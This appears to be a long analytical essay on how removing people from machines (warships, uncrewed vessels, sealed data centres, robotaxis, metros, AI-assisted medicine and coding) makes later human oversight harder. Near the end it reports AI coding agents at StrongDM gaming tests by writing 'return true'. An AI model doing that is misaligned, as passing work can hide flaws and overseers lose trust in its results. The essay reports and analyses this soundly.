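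### Too few bunks on a warship

The Littoral Combat Ship (LCS) is a US warship for shallow coastal waters. Running costs make up about 70 per cent of a warship's lifetime cost, and the Navy hoped to reduce them with a very small crew. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2014), the Navy planned a core crew of 40 to operate the ship. Another 15 to 20 sailors would come aboard with the equipment for each mission, such as clearing mines, and a separate group would look after the helicopter. A frigate had a crew of about 170 and a destroyer about 250.

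Forty people could not do everything a larger crew does, so the Navy moved much of the work ashore. Contractors would do most of the preventive maintenance in port. The ship had no administrative staff and no training department, because the Navy expected sailors to arrive fully trained and spend their time operating the ship.

In 2013 the Navy sent the first ship of the class, USS Freedom, to Singapore for ten months. Internal studies had warned that a crew of 40 would be overworked, so the Navy added ten sailors. The crew still averaged about six hours of sleep a day, which was below the Navy standard of eight and no more than crews of 40 had slept in earlier studies. The ten extra sailors had not finished their training, which can take two years, and experienced sailors had to teach them on the voyage. The mission crew stood watches and helped repair the engines. At least two contractors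 were also aboard at all times, and engineering sailors told GAO that the ship would not have got under way without them.

Freedom also depended heavily on people based ashore to do much of the work the Navy had taken off the ship. Every 25 days it returned to port for five days of maintenance, which limited how far it could travel. About 30 contractors flew in to do the work. Most of the combat equipment was in sensitive compartments, so sailors had to watch while contractors changed batteries and cleaned filters. Between 2011 and 2014, the number of people supporting the ships from land rose from 271 to 862.

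Larger crews needed more bunks. MarineLink's *Fatigue Afflicts US Navy LCS Crews* reports that the Navy added 20 to Freedom. A Navy report quoted by Chuck Hill's CG Blog (2013) estimated that fitting out the next two ships for up to 98 people, with bunks stacked three high instead of two, would cost $600,000 for one and $700,000 for the other. The estimate did not include the extra food storage and drinking water that 98 people would need. GAO warned that bunks for a core crew of more than 50 would require significant design changes.

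In 2016 the Navy decided to merge the core and mission crews. USNI News (2016) gave the new total as 93 (70 sailors and 23 aviation staff), which nearly filled the 98 bunks. The merged crew was only 10 to 15 people larger than originally planned, because the original plan called for 55 to 60 sailors besides the aviation staff. Navy Times (2023) reported a larger increase on one of the two LCS types, from about 40 sailors to more than 90, but the lower figure probably leaves out people whom the higher one counts.

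The bunks needed to adapt a ship for 98 people cost about 1 per cent of one year's running costs. In 2011 the Navy estimated that operating and supporting 35 of the ships for 25 years would cost $38 billion. By the end of 2018 the estimate had passed $60 billion, both in 2019 dollars, according to GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2022). Spread evenly, that is a rise from about $43 million to $69 million per ship per year.

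The larger crew can't account for the whole increase. The 2011 cost estimate for the ships had only a one-in-ten chance of being high enough, because the Navy had almost no experience operating them. Still, the small crew did not produce the clear saving the Navy had hoped for. GAO found in 2014 that each LCS might cost as much per year to buy and operate as ships with much larger crews. The Defense Department objected that the records for older ships left out some costs.

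Giving sailors the knowledge to maintain the ship was harder than adding bunks. When the Navy began taking maintenance back from contractors, it lacked some of the manufacturers' technical data for the gas turbines, steering, radar, waterjets and life rafts. Sailors could therefore have the tools and authority to repair an engine but lack the instructions. The Navy's original plan had relied on contractors to do the work, and GAO reported in 2022 that the Navy had not decided how to get the data.

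People did return to the work, though. On the Independence type of LCS, contractors did about 95 per cent of the maintenance in 2020. By late 2023, according to Navy Times, Navy teams were doing more than 60 per cent of it, and on the Freedom type the ships' own crews were doing 75 per cent. The LCS supports the claim that return is costly, but not that it is impossible. Return was also easier because the designers had always expected people to live aboard, so the Navy was adding bunks to a ship that already had corridors, a galley and fresh water.

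### A hull with no corridors

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, built the experimental vessel Defiant to find out whether a ship could cross the open ocean with nobody aboard. Defiant is 180 feet long and weighs about 240 metric tons unloaded. Marine Technology News' *Hyliion USX-1 Defiant USV Chosen as Launch Platform* (2026) reports that the designers made "no provision, allowance, or expectation for humans on board".

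DARPA expects this design to improve size, cost, reliability and efficiency in the water, and to give the ship a better chance of surviving rough seas and enemy attack (*System Improvements Testing Underway*, 2026). When DARPA christened the vessel, Greg Avicola, who managed the programme, said in remarks published by Army Recognition that without passageways, the hull needed to be only wide enough for its largest piece of equipment. A narrow hull generally meets less resistance from the water, so the ship should need less fuel. DARPA (2025) adds that the simple hull lets small yards that normally service yachts and tugs build and maintain such a ship.

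These are aims, and nobody has built a crewed version of Defiant to test them against. Some of the savings also go toward equipment that replaces the crew. With no engineer aboard to repair a broken generator at sea, Defiant has to keep going without it. For sea trials of a new power system, the manufacturer Hyliion is to supply four 200-kilowatt units that the Navy can spread around a ship. If one fails, the others can still provide three-quarters of the power.

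The trials have gone reasonably well so far, but they have not tested the most ambitious claim. Army Recognition's *How USX-1 Defiant unmanned surface vessels reshape US naval power* reports that early trials included automated fuelling, high-speed turns and docking without human help. DARPA says that after further activities off California, Defiant travelled another 1,000 nautical miles of open ocean autonomously and reached Long Beach at the end of September 2025. Engineers spent the winter making changes to improve its reliability, and it returned to the water in February 2026. Naval Technology reported in mid-2026 that it was still in final acceptance trials.

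DARPA wants the ship to operate for up to a year without human intervention, while MarineLink's *Arc to Supply Power Management, Electrical Systems for USV Defiant* (2026) gives its endurance as up to 90 days. At ten knots, 1,000 nautical miles takes a little over four days. That is enough to show that the ship can navigate, but it gives little evidence of what condition the engines would be in after three months without a mechanic.

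Having nobody aboard also makes the ship harder to test. DARPA tried out the refuelling equipment earlier with another vessel, pumping water instead of fuel. There were people on both sides, although nobody worked the equipment on the receiving vessel, and they could presumably have stopped the test if something had gone wrong. Observers on a long voyage aboard Defiant would have nowhere to sleep and nothing to eat.

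Technicians can still work on the ship in port, as they did all winter, but they have fewer reasons to go aboard. MarineLink reported in November 2026 that the company Arc would supply an electrical system that could handle faults by itself. People could also start its high-voltage equipment remotely, which once required a technician to be present. This fits the claim that later versions of a machine make less allowance for people, although here the designers had excluded them from the start.

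A crew could hardly return to live on Defiant, because the ship is only as wide as its machinery and has no room for bunks, corridors and water tanks. The Navy would probably find it easier to build a different ship. Someone ashore with a reliable link, good displays and the power to change the ship's orders could still oversee the voyage, but couldn't fix a seized pump in the middle of the Pacific. In September 2026, the Navy announced contracts for 30 medium-sized uncrewed ships at around $40 million each (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs*).

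### Servers on the seabed

A data centre on land employs technicians to replace broken parts. In the spring of 2018, Microsoft tried running one without technicians in the second phase of its Project Natick. It sealed a data centre the size of a shipping container and placed it on the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands. CRN's *Microsoft’s Underwater Data Center A Success; Azure Ahead* reports that it held 864 servers in 12 racks and lay 117 feet down. Microsoft retrieved it in July 2020.

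Microsoft reported that the undersea servers had failed at one-eighth the rate of a control group on land. TechRadar put the losses at eight out of 855 servers in two years, or less than 1 per cent. With so few failures, a handful more or fewer would noticeably change the ratio, so "one-eighth" is a rough figure. AIwire (2020) reported that the land-based version had the same components, so better hardware does not seem to explain the difference.

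According to Microsoft's own account, its researchers suggested two main reasons why servers would last longer where nobody can reach them. They had filled the container with dry nitrogen, which is less corrosive than the oxygen in ordinary air, and nobody was inside to bump into the equipment. On land, a technician replacing one broken part may loosen a cable or knock the machine beside it. Fortune (2020) also mentions humidity and temperature changes as causes of failure on land.

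Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment could not separate them because it added nitrogen and removed technicians at the same time. A fairer test of the technicians' effect would compare two sealed rooms full of nitrogen, with technicians occasionally entering one of them using breathing equipment. If nitrogen accounts for most of the benefit, we can learn little from Natick about the harm technicians do. The researchers sent some failed servers and cables to Microsoft's headquarters to look for the cause.

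The conditions that may have protected the servers also ruled out repairs. To reach a broken server, someone would have had to raise the container, unbolt its end and slide out the racks, which would also have let in ordinary air. Nobody could have worked in the nitrogen without a separate air supply. Microsoft therefore had to leave each failed server in place until it raised the whole container.

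That trade-off can be worthwhile. Suppose 80 of 1,000 servers on land fail in two years and technicians replace them all, while only ten of 1,000 fail in a sealed container. The container still has 990 working servers without any technicians. Ben Cutler, who led the project, told Microsoft's writers that the losses were well below the level at which the container would merely match a data centre on land.

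Sealing servers away from technicians looks worse if many of them share a defect. If a bad batch of power supplies disabled 300 of the 1,000 servers, technicians on land could replace the parts over a few weeks, but a sealed container would lose 30% of its capacity until someone raised it. Nothing like that happened to Natick, but one container running for two years is too little evidence to tell how often it would. Microsoft has since shelved the project, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center*, so fewer failures were evidently not enough reason to continue.

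Natick removed the people who repaired the servers, but others could still operate them remotely. The servers did computing work for Covid-19 research during the experiment, so people on land must have been able to assign them tasks. For many purposes, an overseer of a computer needs only this kind of remote access. Someone who has to stop a program or inspect its results gains little from standing beside the server, as long as the connection works and the computer still responds to commands.

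### Robotaxis with and without steering wheels

Relying on a remote connection is more worrying when the machine is in the middle of a street. Companies that run robotaxis, self-driving cars that carry paying passengers, employ remote staff to help when a car's software cannot reliably choose what to do. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest US service, has used adapted cars in San Francisco that still have a driver's seat and a steering wheel. Zoox, owned by Amazon, designed a vehicle without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and used the space for two rows of seats facing each other.

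If a Waymo car stops in front of a fire station, a firefighter can in principle get in and drive it away. This still depends on the company's procedures and software, because the doors have to open and the car has to accept manual control. A Zoox vehicle has no manual controls, so police or firefighters have to push it, have it towed, or reach the company and get it to move the vehicle remotely. A steering wheel therefore helps most when the company is slow to answer.

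US safety standards still generally assume that a car has a driver, but regulators are allowing some cars without one. On 30 July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) exempted Zoox from several of these standards. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a law firm's guide, calls this the first such exemption for a self-driving passenger vehicle with no manual controls. Zoox must keep reporting data to the agency. The exemption covers up to 5,000 vehicles over two years, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). Zoox had 105 demonstration vehicles at the time.

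NHTSA has also proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for fully autonomous vehicles. Tesla has the most to gain, according to The Next Web's *Trump DOT proposes dropping the brake pedal requirement for fully autonomous vehicles*. In early 2026, Tesla began producing its two-seat Cybercab, which is designed to work without a steering wheel or pedals. The company had never applied for an exemption and was waiting for the rules to change.

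### A thousand cars asking for help

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals and mobile networks. Many of Waymo's cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening. It had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo (2025) explained that it programmes its cars to treat a junction with a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but that a car sometimes requests confirmation from a person first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage affected junctions across the city at once, and requests arrived faster than the remote staff could answer them, so some cars waited for replies on streets that were already congested.

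This can happen quickly. Suppose 20 remote workers can each answer one request a minute, and the cars normally send five a minute between them. There is hardly ever a queue. If a power cut raises the requests to 30 a minute, the queue grows by ten a minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting. The last of them will wait 15 minutes. Waymo can therefore have enough staff for ordinary days and still have too few in a power cut, which creates the same problem at hundreds of junctions.

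A stationary car can also lengthen the queue by blocking other cars. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might have to move particular cars first to clear such a jam, which is difficult if they see each car as a separate request. Each worker might give the right answer about one car without seeing the jam.

In the terms used for the flight engineer, Waymo's staff had an interface and presumably the skill and authority to answer, but requests came too fast for them to manage. The steering wheels were little help because the driver's seats were empty. Clearing the streets by hand would have required hundreds of people to reach the cars and drive them away.

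City officials had little direct control. When Mayor Daniel Lurie heard that Waymo's cars were obstructing emergency vehicles, he called one of the company's chief executives to ask for the cars to be removed. He later said the city needed a direct line to the company during such events (The San Francisco Standard, 2025). Waymo told its cars to pull over, then brought them back to its depots in waves.

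Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. The distinction is useful but hard to draw, because Waymo's engineers had decided when a car should ask for help, which made sense only if someone could answer in time. Koopman also argued, in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake.

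Waymo responded with a software update to help its cars cross dark junctions "more decisively", according to Smart Cities Dive. It also promised better emergency procedures and updated training for police and firefighters. If the cars ask remote staff for confirmation less often, the staff are less likely to be overwhelmed, but they will also check fewer of the cars' decisions. This matters little if staff almost always confirmed what the car was about to do, but if they sometimes prevented a mistake, Waymo has given up some safety at these junctions to keep traffic moving.

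### Driverless trains with a driving desk

Metro railways have run without drivers for much longer than cars have, and some have kept their driving controls. Engineers rank them by grades of automation. In grade 2, according to Intelligent Transport's *Automated Metros*, the equipment accelerates and brakes the train while a staff member keeps watch. Grade 3 needs no driver, but an attendant on board supervises the doors and deals with emergencies. In grade 4 the train can run with no staff. By the end of 2020, 48 cities had at least one fully automated line, according to UITP, the international association of public transport.

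London's Docklands Light Railway opened in the 1980s as a driverless system. According to ORR, the British rail regulator, its designers also made it capable of running unattended, although in normal service it carries an attendant. Instead of a separate driver's cab, the trains have a driving desk at the front, normally locked under a cover, with passenger seats beside it. If the automatic equipment fails, the attendant can unlock the desk and drive. Wikipedia's *List of driverless train systems* includes emergency driving among the attendant's duties on grade 3 trains generally.

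The railway gained most of the benefits of removing the cab, including more space for passengers, while keeping the manual controls. This is good evidence that automation doesn't have to eliminate those controls, even on a train designed from the start to run without a driver.

Including the desk was also unusually easy. Rails steer the train, so the desk needs little more than controls for power and brakes and a view of the track. The attendant needs no bunk or galley, and the train already has air, heating and a floor for its passengers. The railway also has a strong reason to keep the desk, because one stranded train can block every train behind it. Adding a comparable place for people to Defiant would have meant making the whole ship larger for someone who might never come aboard.

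The attendant matters as much as the driving desk. On the Docklands Light Railway, someone trained to drive is already on the train when it stops. On a fully unattended line, passengers may have to wait for staff to come from the nearest station, perhaps on foot through a tunnel, before anyone can use the desk.

Some European railway companies and manufacturers are working on a way to avoid the walk. In *Documentation of use cases for Remote Driving* (2025), Europe's Rail, a research partnership backed by the European Union, describes a driver in a control centre who takes full control of a train when its automation degrades. The same person might drive trains from the depot to the station, a task the automation does not yet cover. That would give remote drivers regular practice, which Waymo's staff do not get from confirming a car's choice at a junction. But remote driving also makes the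 train's backup depend on a communications link, and the power cut that darkened San Francisco's traffic signals also took down mobile networks.

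## Why does a return become harder with time?

An attendant on a Docklands train who had not driven for ten years might not remember how to use the driving desk, though the desk under its cover would probably still work. Organisations can lose skills this way when people stop doing a job, and other changes also make a return harder. Designers make choices that the person's presence had ruled out, other equipment comes to depend on the new arrangement, training courses close, and managers stop budgeting for the post. These changes can take anywhere from months to decades.

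### The old job disappears

If automation only moved tasks from a person to a machine, an organisation could reverse it by handing the tasks back. Much early thinking treated automation roughly this way. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts compared what people and machines each do well, and engineers used such comparisons to divide up the work. According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), the approach became known as the MABA-MABA list, from "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

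Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argued that lists dividing tasks between people and machines don't work because automation changes people's work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. A flight engineer who moved from a 727 to an MD-11 would have to supervise the computers that run the pumps and valves, which the old job never involved. Bringing the engineer back would mean creating a new job, and experience in the old one would help less with each new generation of equipment.

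We can't tell from this argument how fast the work changes. On the 767, the flight engineer's old job was still recognisable, and Ansett's existing engineers needed only some retraining.

### Designing past human limits

Removing a person from a machine may at first leave only an empty seat. Later designs use the space for something else, and restoring the seat then means giving up whatever replaced it. Once nobody has to work inside, designers can also choose conditions that no person could tolerate, such as the nitrogen atmosphere in Microsoft's sealed data centre.

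Speed can exclude people in the same way, though less visibly than a missing corridor. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial control rooms, that automation may "expand rather than eliminate problems" with human operators. One of her examples is a computer that makes decisions because it can do so faster than a person and take more into account. An operator can't check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

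Suppose a clerk approves 60 decisions an hour, and the organisation then drops the approvals and lets the process run at 6,000 an hour. Restoring the old check would require either 100 clerks or slowing the process by 99 per cent. One clerk could still inspect one decision in every hundred, which may be enough to spot a common fault but would miss most rare ones. The organisation could probably slow the process down easily in the first week, but after a few years its customers may expect answers within seconds.

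### Path dependence

Economists call a process path-dependent when its outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including accidental ones. The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) attributes its survival to three conditions. Typists' skills had to match the machines, so each typist who learned QWERTY gave employers a reason to buy QWERTY machines. The system became cheaper for each user as more people used it. And typists could not easily recover the effort of learning it.

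Brian Arthur set out a mathematical version in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Buyers arrive one at a time in random order. Some prefer technology A and others prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Suppose those who prefer B initially value it at 10 points more than A, and every user adds one point to the value of the technology they choose. Once A is more than 10 users ahead, these buyers choose A too. Every later buyer then chooses A, and B can't catch up, even if it would be better with the same number of users.

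The 767 partly fits this pattern. Every airline that accepted the two-pilot cockpit made it easier to find pilots, simulators and second-hand aircraft for that version. When Ansett wanted another 767 in 1994, the one it bought had the standard two-pilot cockpit, and its pilots had to learn both cockpits.

But airlines saved a salary by choosing two pilots, and they would probably have preferred the smaller crew even if every other airline had chosen three. The theory helps explain why Ansett found it awkward to remain an exception, but we don't need it to explain why the others changed.

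In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that the evidence for a better keyboard than QWERTY was weak, partly because August Dvorak, the designer of its main rival, was connected with the most favourable tests. They later pointed out that keeping an old arrangement is wasteful only if the benefits of changing it would exceed the cost. An airline that would have to spend millions to restore an engineer's panel may be locked in and still be right to leave the cockpit as it is.

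### Losing practice

A person can also lose the ability to step in while still working beside the machine. Bainbridge observed that experienced operators who only monitor a process may become inexperienced. They will also probably have to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal running. In the plants she discussed, manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

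Better automation can make a return harder, because people get fewer chances to practise. In a talk for NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) compared automation, which helps when it is correct but hurts when it fails, to a tree: "The higher the tree, the harder it falls."

The most widely discussed evidence that AI has this effect comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. The AI was switched off on some days, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

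The study included 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI by 19 doctors, each of whom had already done more than 2,000. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients (226 of 795) before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) afterwards. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

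The study was not a randomised comparison of doctors with and without exposure to AI, so something else may have changed. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382, including those done with AI, in the second. Busier doctors might have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. The largest falls were at the two centres with the highest initial rates, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

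Another result makes it less clear that the doctors had lost skill. Even with AI switched on, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, fewer than they had found unaided before AI was introduced. Perhaps relying on AI had weakened their own search so much that its help didn't make up the difference. But a change in patients or workload could have lowered their detection rates both with and without AI.

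Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and focused when working without AI. This seems more likely than doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience forgetting within three months how to recognize an adenoma. The difference matters for re-entry because people may regain the habit of searching carefully faster than they can relearn a skill.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the study, argued that doctors may be moving their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They considered this unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or wrong. In a published reply, the Polish researchers said that their study was meant to generate hypotheses.

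Later evidence is more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp at least five millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
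|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before the AI was introduced. Without adjusting for differences between patients, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The corresponding Polish estimate was 0.70. The Norwegian result is evidence against a lasting loss that large, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. The evidence is weaker for the less experienced doctors, three of whom did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

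Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once people stop using the AI. In a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, unaided detection did not decline over three years of AI use, and doctors who started with high detection rates improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about that study, notes that it covered one centre and that its team included developers of the AI.

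The colonoscopy studies give little support to the idea that experienced people permanently lose their skill within months of getting help from AI. But the doctors kept doing colonoscopies throughout, whereas the flight engineers who left the cockpit stopped working on aircraft subsystems in flight. No colonoscopy study tests how ten years without practice would affect a doctor's skill.

### People who never learned the job

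Bainbridge saw a bigger problem for the next generation of operators. The first people to supervise an automated plant have usually run it by hand, but their successors haven't. The plant may seem well supervised for years because it still employs people who learned under the old system.

Suppose an airline has 60 flight engineers when it abolishes the post, and two retire each year. After 15 years it still employs 30, perhaps in other jobs, but none has done the work in that time. To train and certify anyone new, it needs instructors, examiners and an aircraft that still has an engineer's station.

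People can also fail to learn a skill while apparently doing the job. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study conducted through a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, tested this with 52 programmers. None had used Trio, a library for writing Python programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant for help, including for the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

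The group with AI scored 50 per cent on average and the other group 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 per cent rather than 17. The largest gap was in debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work, which is an important skill for anyone supervising AI-written code. One likely reason is that programmers without AI had more practice at it. They had a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group.

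Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who handed over all the coding finished in 19.5 minutes on average but scored 39 per cent. Seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent, almost as high as the group without AI. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been better learners.

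The AI group was not significantly faster overall. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Goedecke objects that many participants retyped the AI's code instead of pasting it, which slowed them down. He also points out that the model they used, GPT-4o, was already old. Even if people learn less from each task, they may make up for it by completing more tasks. Someone who learns 75 per cent as much per task would need to do a third more tasks to learn the same amount, if each new task teaches as much as the last.

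That is possible for general knowledge of a codebase, but less convincing for debugging if the AI prevents most of the errors people would learn from. The experiment can't settle the question, because it lasted about an hour and the participants had little reason to learn Trio. It also measured how well people learned something new, so it isn't evidence that experienced programmers forget what they know.

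In a later experiment, reported in *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game. Some used an AI agent that edited the code directly, while others had a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. The students with the agent produced more accurate code at first but understood it much less well. When both groups had to add features without the agent, the students who had used it did not do much better, despite starting with better code.

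The agent also hid differences in ability. Among its users, students with weaker backgrounds submitted code as accurate as stronger students' code, but they understood it less. An employer who judged them by their finished work couldn't tell who could take over if the agent failed.

Other studies suggest the same but provide weaker evidence of cause. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site and found that stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to elite competitions. This may be because people who already practise seriously use AI to practise more, while others use it to avoid practice.

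### Smaller crews become normal

Organisations have trouble noticing these losses because they mostly measure output. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the data now collected on AI adoption show the use of existing skills far more readily than the formation of new ones, and so would not reveal it if AI were eroding learning on a large scale. The paper doesn't claim that this is happening.

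A manager can see exactly what a spare person costs, as Ansett could with its engineers, but not the accident or rebuilding project that person might prevent. Once the post is gone, next year's budget starts from the lower figure. Anyone who wants the post back then has to justify new spending, whereas previously anyone who wanted to remove it had to justify the cut.

Safety rules can shift in a similar way when each new design is judged against an earlier one. Boeing, for example, compared the workload of the 757 and 767 with that of the 737, another two-pilot aircraft. If each new cockpit were 3 per cent more demanding than the last, and no test could detect such a small difference, workload would rise by about 16 per cent over five generations. The method has this weakness, but there is no sign that workload in airliners actually rose this way. The FAA found that the changes to the DC-9-80's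 cockpit had reduced its pilots' workload.

### What readiness is worth

An organisation can slow many of these losses by spending money each year to keep people, tools and records ready for a return. Suppose this readiness cost is 50,000 a year, and a return costs 100,000 with readiness and 2.2 million without it. Readiness then saves 2.1 million each time it is needed.

Readiness costs 50,000 a year and saves 2.1 million when a return is needed, so it breaks even if the chance of needing one is about 2.4 per cent a year, or one return every 42 years on average. At 5 per cent, the expected saving is 105,000 a year, about twice the cost, but at 2 per cent it is only 42,000, which is less than the cost.

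| Yearly chance of needing a return | Expected yearly cost with readiness | Expected yearly cost without |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 55,000 | 110,000 |
| 2.4% | 52,400 | 52,400 |
| 2% | 52,000 | 44,000 |

The decision depends on whether the annual risk of needing the overseers back is 2 per cent or 5 per cent, and experience is a poor guide to which it is. The chance of going 20 years without needing them is 67 per cent at the lower risk and 36 per cent at the higher, so a manager who has had 20 quiet years could easily be facing either risk.

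The sum also leaves out harm that occurs while nobody can step in. If a failure did 3 million of damage during the months of rebuilding, and a ready overseer would have prevented it, the break-even chance would fall to about 1 per cent. If passengers or neighbours suffer much of that damage, the organisation may not count it. On the other hand, readiness may not work when needed. If it works only half the time, and the organisation pays the full 2.2 million the other half, the original break-even chance doubles to 4.8 per cent.

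An unprepared return also gets more expensive with time. Suppose it costs 300,000 in the first year after the overseer leaves, because the equipment and people are still around, and 100,000 more each year until it reaches 2.2 million in year 20. With a 5 per cent yearly risk, readiness saves an expected 10,000 in the first year, far less than it costs. The expected saving doesn't cover that year's cost until the ninth year.

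Over the 20 years, readiness costs 50,000 a year and saves an average of 57,500, but a manager who looks at one year at a time would cut it immediately. The organisation can't wait until year nine to start paying, because by then it would have to rebuild what readiness was supposed to preserve. The gain is small, however, and an interest rate of 5 per cent would eliminate it, since the costs come early and most of the savings come late.

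### When to let readiness lapse

It can therefore be sensible to stop maintaining readiness even when a later return would be very expensive. The organisation might do more good by spending the 50,000 on a backup machine or on preventing the failures that would require a return. Airlines that stopped paying flight engineers could spend the money on better aircraft and warning systems, and flying became much safer.

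Keeping someone around with little to do can also make things worse. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. In 1981, manufacturers similarly warned that a bored third crew member might distract the pilots. An idle overseer may also lead others to believe wrongly that someone is checking.

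Overseers can make mistakes when they act. Suppose a machine makes 100 errors in a million decisions, and an overseer catches half of them but wrongly changes one in every thousand correct decisions. The overseer prevents 50 errors and adds about 1,000. The overseer would still be worthwhile if the 50 were fatal and the 1,000 were trivial, or if the overseer could only pause the machine and ask for a second opinion. To judge whether an overseer is worthwhile, an organisation has to know how often that person is wrong, which is hard to find out when they almost never have to act.

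## What do AI-run workflows lose when people stop overseeing them?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. In an AI-run workflow, agents do the work and pass results to one another with little or no human involvement. Such a workflow can keep more detailed records than any cockpit, and its owners can usually switch it off. But when people stop overseeing it, they tend to lose the things that made the work possible to follow, such as the explanations colleagues wrote for one another and the pauses in which someone could read them and object. The best evidence comes from software development, where some programmers have already stopped reading the code they produce.

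### Interface and habitability without a cockpit

Suppose a company wants to change the program that decides which employees can open which files. On an ordinary team, a programmer edits a copy of the code and writes a paragraph explaining the change. A colleague reads the explanation and the changed lines, and may raise objections before approving them. Someone with the right permission then releases the new version. The team keeps every earlier version so it can restore one if needed.

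The reviewer's interface includes the explanation of a code change and the altered lines. The wait for approval makes the process workable for people, because nothing more happens to the change until a person has understood it. The reviewer also needs permission to see the code and block its release.

Agents can work without most of this. One agent can pass another a dozen files and a long log at three in the morning, and the second can start immediately. Once nobody has to approve the changes, the whole process can gradually change to suit the agents.

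| What an overseer needs | With human review | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable intermediate results | A short explanation and the altered lines | Long logs, or data that only programs use |
| Points where work can stop | Each change waits for approval | The next agent starts at once |
| Access rights | Reviewers can open the code and block a release | People's accounts lapse and only agents hold the permissions |
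| Manageable pace and volume | As fast as people can read | As fast as the computers allow |

These losses are avoidable. It takes almost no effort to keep a reviewer's account open, but running the workflow at its old pace may mean giving up most of what the agents could produce.

### Building software without reading the code

StrongDM sells software that controls who can get into a company's computer systems. In July 2025, its chief technology officer, McCarthy, and two other engineers formed a team to build software entirely with AI agents. The team's rules forbid people to write or review the code. McCarthy (2026) described the results in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*.

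The team wrote "Hands off!" into its charter in the first hour, then found that it could make little progress without tests. When it added them, the agents took shortcuts. They sometimes wrote "return true", an instruction that makes part of a program give the result "true" for any input. A program that lets everybody open a file, for example, would pass a test that only checks whether an authorised employee can open it.

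The engineers therefore replaced ordinary tests with scenarios, their term for descriptions of how a customer would use the software from start to finish. They often store these away from the code so the agents writing the program can't tailor it to them. Other AI models judge whether each run would have satisfied the user, and the team calls the share of runs they accept "satisfaction". If agents run 100 scenarios ten times each and the models accept 950 of the 1,000 runs, satisfaction is 95 per cent. The score alone doesn't show whether the other 50 runs had minor flaws or serious ones, such as giving a stranger access to the payroll.

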